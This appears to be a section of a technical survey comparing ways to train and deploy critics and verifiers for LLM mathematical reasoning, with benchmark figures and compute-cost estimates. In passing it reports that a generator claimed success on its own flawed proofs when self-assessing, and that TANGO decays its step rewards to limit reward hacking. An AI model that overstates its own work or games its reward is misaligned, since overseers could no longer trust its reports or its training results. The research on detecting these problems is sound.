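| DeepSeekMath-V2's self-assessment | No | Yes | No |
| Danus | No | No | Yes |

A critique model takes up extra memory only if it has its own weights. Using the same weights in a separate context avoids this, but the model has to process the solution again.

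### The case for one model

Solving and judging draw on much of the same knowledge, so a model that learns one may get better at the other. Training also produces the necessary data for free. Reinforcement learning makes the generator write thousands of solutions, and answer matching marks each one right or wrong. Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the Value Back in RL*, used these marked solutions to teach the same model to answer "Is this solution correct?" with "Yes" or "No". Their method, RL^V, maximises

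reinforcement learning objective + w × log probability of the right verdict

where w sets the weight of verification. The score of a solution is the probability of "Yes", so the model writes no critique, and scoring takes a single pass through the network. This makes RL^V cheap in tokens as well as memory, but it can't tell the generator what to fix.

Sareen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH for three hours on four processors, and ran plain reinforcement learning for the same time. The paper's main results are an accuracy gain of more than 20% on MATH when sampling many solutions, and an 8- to 32-fold improvement in sampling efficiency. On MATH-500, with 512 solutions per problem, the gain was 4%.

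The baseline was also weak. The generator judged its own solutions without being trained to do so, so the efficiency figures partly reflect how poor those judgments were. A comparison with majority voting is more informative. When the RL^V verifier scored solutions from the model before reinforcement learning, weighting the vote by its scores raised accuracy by 5% over a plain vote.

The combined model, which used the same weights to solve problems and verify solutions, judged solutions about as accurately as a separate verifier trained on solutions from the same run. How much solution accuracy fell depended on the reinforcement learning method. With GRPO, increasing w raised verdict accuracy from about 50%, no better than guessing on this balanced test, to about 80%, but lowered solution accuracy from about 54% to 35%.

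The trade-off was much milder with leave-one-out PPO, a similar method that compares each solution's reward with the average of the others in its group. Problem-solving accuracy peaked when w was about 1 and declined slightly at higher values. Learning to judge also improved the model's first attempts. One model can therefore do both jobs, but training has to balance them carefully. Hosseini and colleagues' DPO verifier, for example, got worse at solving problems.

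### Training two models together

*RL Tango* (2025) also trains solving and judging at the same time, but it uses a separate 7-billion-parameter model for each. It is therefore evidence for joint training but provides little evidence about sharing weights.

The generator gets three updates for each verifier update. As in STRIDE, the verifier comments on and labels every step, and its reward depends mainly on its overall verdict. The generator receives the usual reward for the final answer, plus a reward for each of the solution's K steps, which is 1/K if the verifier approves the step and −1/K if not. The step rewards start with a weight of 0.1, which falls to 0.001 during training to limit reward hacking.

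Early in training, most solutions were wrong, and the verifier learned to reject everything. The researchers fixed this by giving more weight to whichever kind of solution was rarer.

TANGO's nine-point average gain over GRPO includes a rise from 74.6% to 81.4% on MATH-500, or 34 more problems solved. The doubling of accuracy on AIME 2025, from 10% to 20%, represents only three more problems. The generator produced all of these results without the verifier, so the verifier used no compute after training.

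The verifier added to the compute needed for training. The TANGO paper reports matching the accuracy of 200 GRPO steps with 60 generator steps, a 3.3-fold improvement. But training also included 40 preparatory steps and about 20 verifier updates, for a total of about 120 steps, and the verifier had to write comments on every solution. The saving in compute is therefore much smaller than 3.3-fold, if there is one.

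An experiment on a simpler task, joining the last letters of a list of words, supports training the generator and verifier together. The generator did best when both models kept learning. With a frozen verifier, it ended up less accurate than with plain GRPO, because the verifier's incorrect step labels misled it early in training.

### The case for separation

A generator that misread "each" in Tim's problem may misread it again when it checks its solution. This risk fits the finding of *When Does Verification Pay Off?* that models gain little from checking their own solutions. A generator may also be too lenient with its own work. *DeepSeekMath-V2* reports that a generator tended to claim success when it wrote and assessed a proof in the same response, even where a separate verifier easily found flaws.

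Liu, Gao and colleagues argued in *Danus* (July 2026) that separating the worker's context from the verifier's is essential. In their system, several workers try to prove statements that might help solve a research problem. A verifier checks each proof, and an accepted statement becomes a fact that later proofs can cite. The verifier starts afresh for each submission. Its context should contain only the submission and the facts cited there, so that the worker's plans and failed attempts can't influence the verifier. They hold that telling a model to check its own work has only a mild effect on invented claims.

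The workers and the verifier both run on GPT-5.5, so they differ only in their contexts and instructions. The system has nevertheless produced proofs of several open conjectures. The largest proof, about combinatorial structures called matroids, rests on 664 facts, in chains up to 54 facts long.

An argument this long needs a very strict verifier. If each fact had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, all 664 would be right only about 0.1% of the time. Even if that chance were 0.1%, they would all be right only about half the time. Human experts checked the finished proofs and found only a handful of mistakes that the verifier had missed, which is strong evidence that a model can check its own kind of work in a fresh context.

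The researchers didn't test a verifier that could see the worker's reasoning, so their result isn't evidence that isolating the verifier was necessary. An earlier system, Rethlas, failed three times when they ran it on the matroid problem, but it had the same kind of verifier, so the comparison shows the value of many workers sharing facts.

A fresh context doesn't remove every shared error. In a problem about singularities, a worker relied on a published definition that was wrong. The verifier treats cited references as correct, so it accepted the argument. Human experts found the mistake, and the system withdrew 23 facts before repairing the proof. In the early work on QED, a separate call also missed some subtle flaws.

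Separate weights might help with such errors, but there is little evidence that they do. When Gupta and colleagues replaced their Qwen judges with gpt-oss-20b and kept Qwen as the solver, the share of certified answers that were right changed from 75.4% to 74.1%. The share of attempts certified fell from 30.5% to 19.3%. The swap brought no visible benefit, although the two sets of certified answers differ too much for a precise comparison.

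The evidence favours training the critic to judge and giving it a separate context, which takes little extra compute. Using separate weights as well is harder to justify on these results, unless there is reason to think the generator and critic share an important blind spot. MiniMax combined the two approaches in MaxProof, using outside models to judge proofs during training and a single merged model afterwards.

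### Criticising only the failures

In training on problems with an answer key, the critic could comment only on groups in which every attempt fails, where GRPO has no signal. If the generator solves a problem 25% of the time, all eight attempts in a group fail about 10% of the time, and this rises to 66% if it solves the problem 5% of the time. The critic would then work mostly on the problems where its advice can add the most.

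A new problem has no answer key, so something else has to decide which solutions deserve a check. Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Think Again or Think Longer?*, trained small models to make this decision for Qwen3-4B. The decision depends on the problem, the first attempt, and signs such as its length and whether it ended normally. If a check seems likely to help, Qwen3-4B tests its own answer in at least two ways and changes it only if a test fails. On MATH-500, the results were:

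| Policy | Accuracy | Tokens per problem | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt, up to 4,096 tokens | 59.0% | 4,313 | none |
| Check every answer | 75.5% | 8,125 | 2.2% |
| Check 48% of answers | 76.3% | 7,104 | 1.0% |
| First attempt, up to 8,192 tokens | 76.0% | 5,124 | none |

Checking about half the answers was as accurate as checking them all, and it changed fewer correct answers to wrong ones. But letting the generator write a longer first attempt worked just as well and used 28% fewer tokens. Many of the original failures were solutions cut off by the length limit, so the check often finished them.

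The pattern is clearer on GSM8K. Only 38 of 1,319 first attempts hit the limit, and checking those raised their accuracy from 15.8% to 52.6%. Checking every attempt that had ended normally lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.6%. A simple rule based on features such as length and completion chose what to check nearly as well as a trained language model did, so this choice can take almost no compute.

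Using the verifier selectively can also help within a solution. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) used learned rules to decide which partial solutions to send to a verifier. On MATH-500, this gave 51.8% accuracy with 54 verifier calls, compared with 45.0% and 64 calls when the verifier judged every partial solution.

### Using a smaller critic

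If the verifier's size is a fraction ρ of the generator's, the cost formula becomes

C = S(1 + ρλV)

With a 32-billion-parameter generator and a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, ρ is about 0.05, and the compute for four solutions with 32 long verifications each falls from 260 to about 16. A small verifier may miss more errors, although Cobbe and colleagues found that a large generator with a small verifier did better than the reverse.

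Montgomery and colleagues reduced computation even further by having their small verifier output only a score. Scoring 32 solutions took about 2% of the arithmetic and 0.1% of the time needed to write them. Choosing the highest-scoring solution gave 60.8% on AIME 2025, less than the 66.6% from a majority vote. But adding up the scores of all the solutions that reached each answer, and choosing the answer with the highest total, gave 68.8%. The same method raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 83.4% to 85.6%. These gains amount to less than one problem per exam, but they require very little extra computation.

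Checking each of the 32 solutions once with Heimdall, which writes out its checks, took about 55% more compute than writing the solutions. At its best setting, two checks per solution, Heimdall did better than the small verifier only when the budget exceeded the compute needed to write about 35 solutions. With smaller budgets, it was better to write more solutions and score them with the small verifier.

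Models can also share part of their weights. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) considers two 7-billion-parameter verifiers that differ only in the last 4 of their 28 layers. If both read the same text, the first 24 layers need to run only once, so together the verifiers need about as much computation as one model with 8 billion parameters instead of 14 billion, though this is an estimate rather than a measurement. Training a critic through small add-on weights, as Singhi and colleagues did, offers a similar saving in memory, because one copy of the base model can serve both roles.

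### Leaving the critic behind after training

Using critiques only during training saves the most computation at test time. The generators in Critique-GRPO, STRIDE and TANGO are trained this way and solve test problems without a critic. Math-Minos applies the same idea to a verifier.

Suppose the critiques in a training run take as much compute as generating a million solutions, and the generator later solves 100 million problems. The critiques then add 1% to the compute per solution. A critic that checks every solution after training, and writes as much as the generator, adds at least 100%. However, a generator that has learned from critiques still makes mistakes, so a user who needs to know whether a particular proof is valid still needs someone or something to check it.
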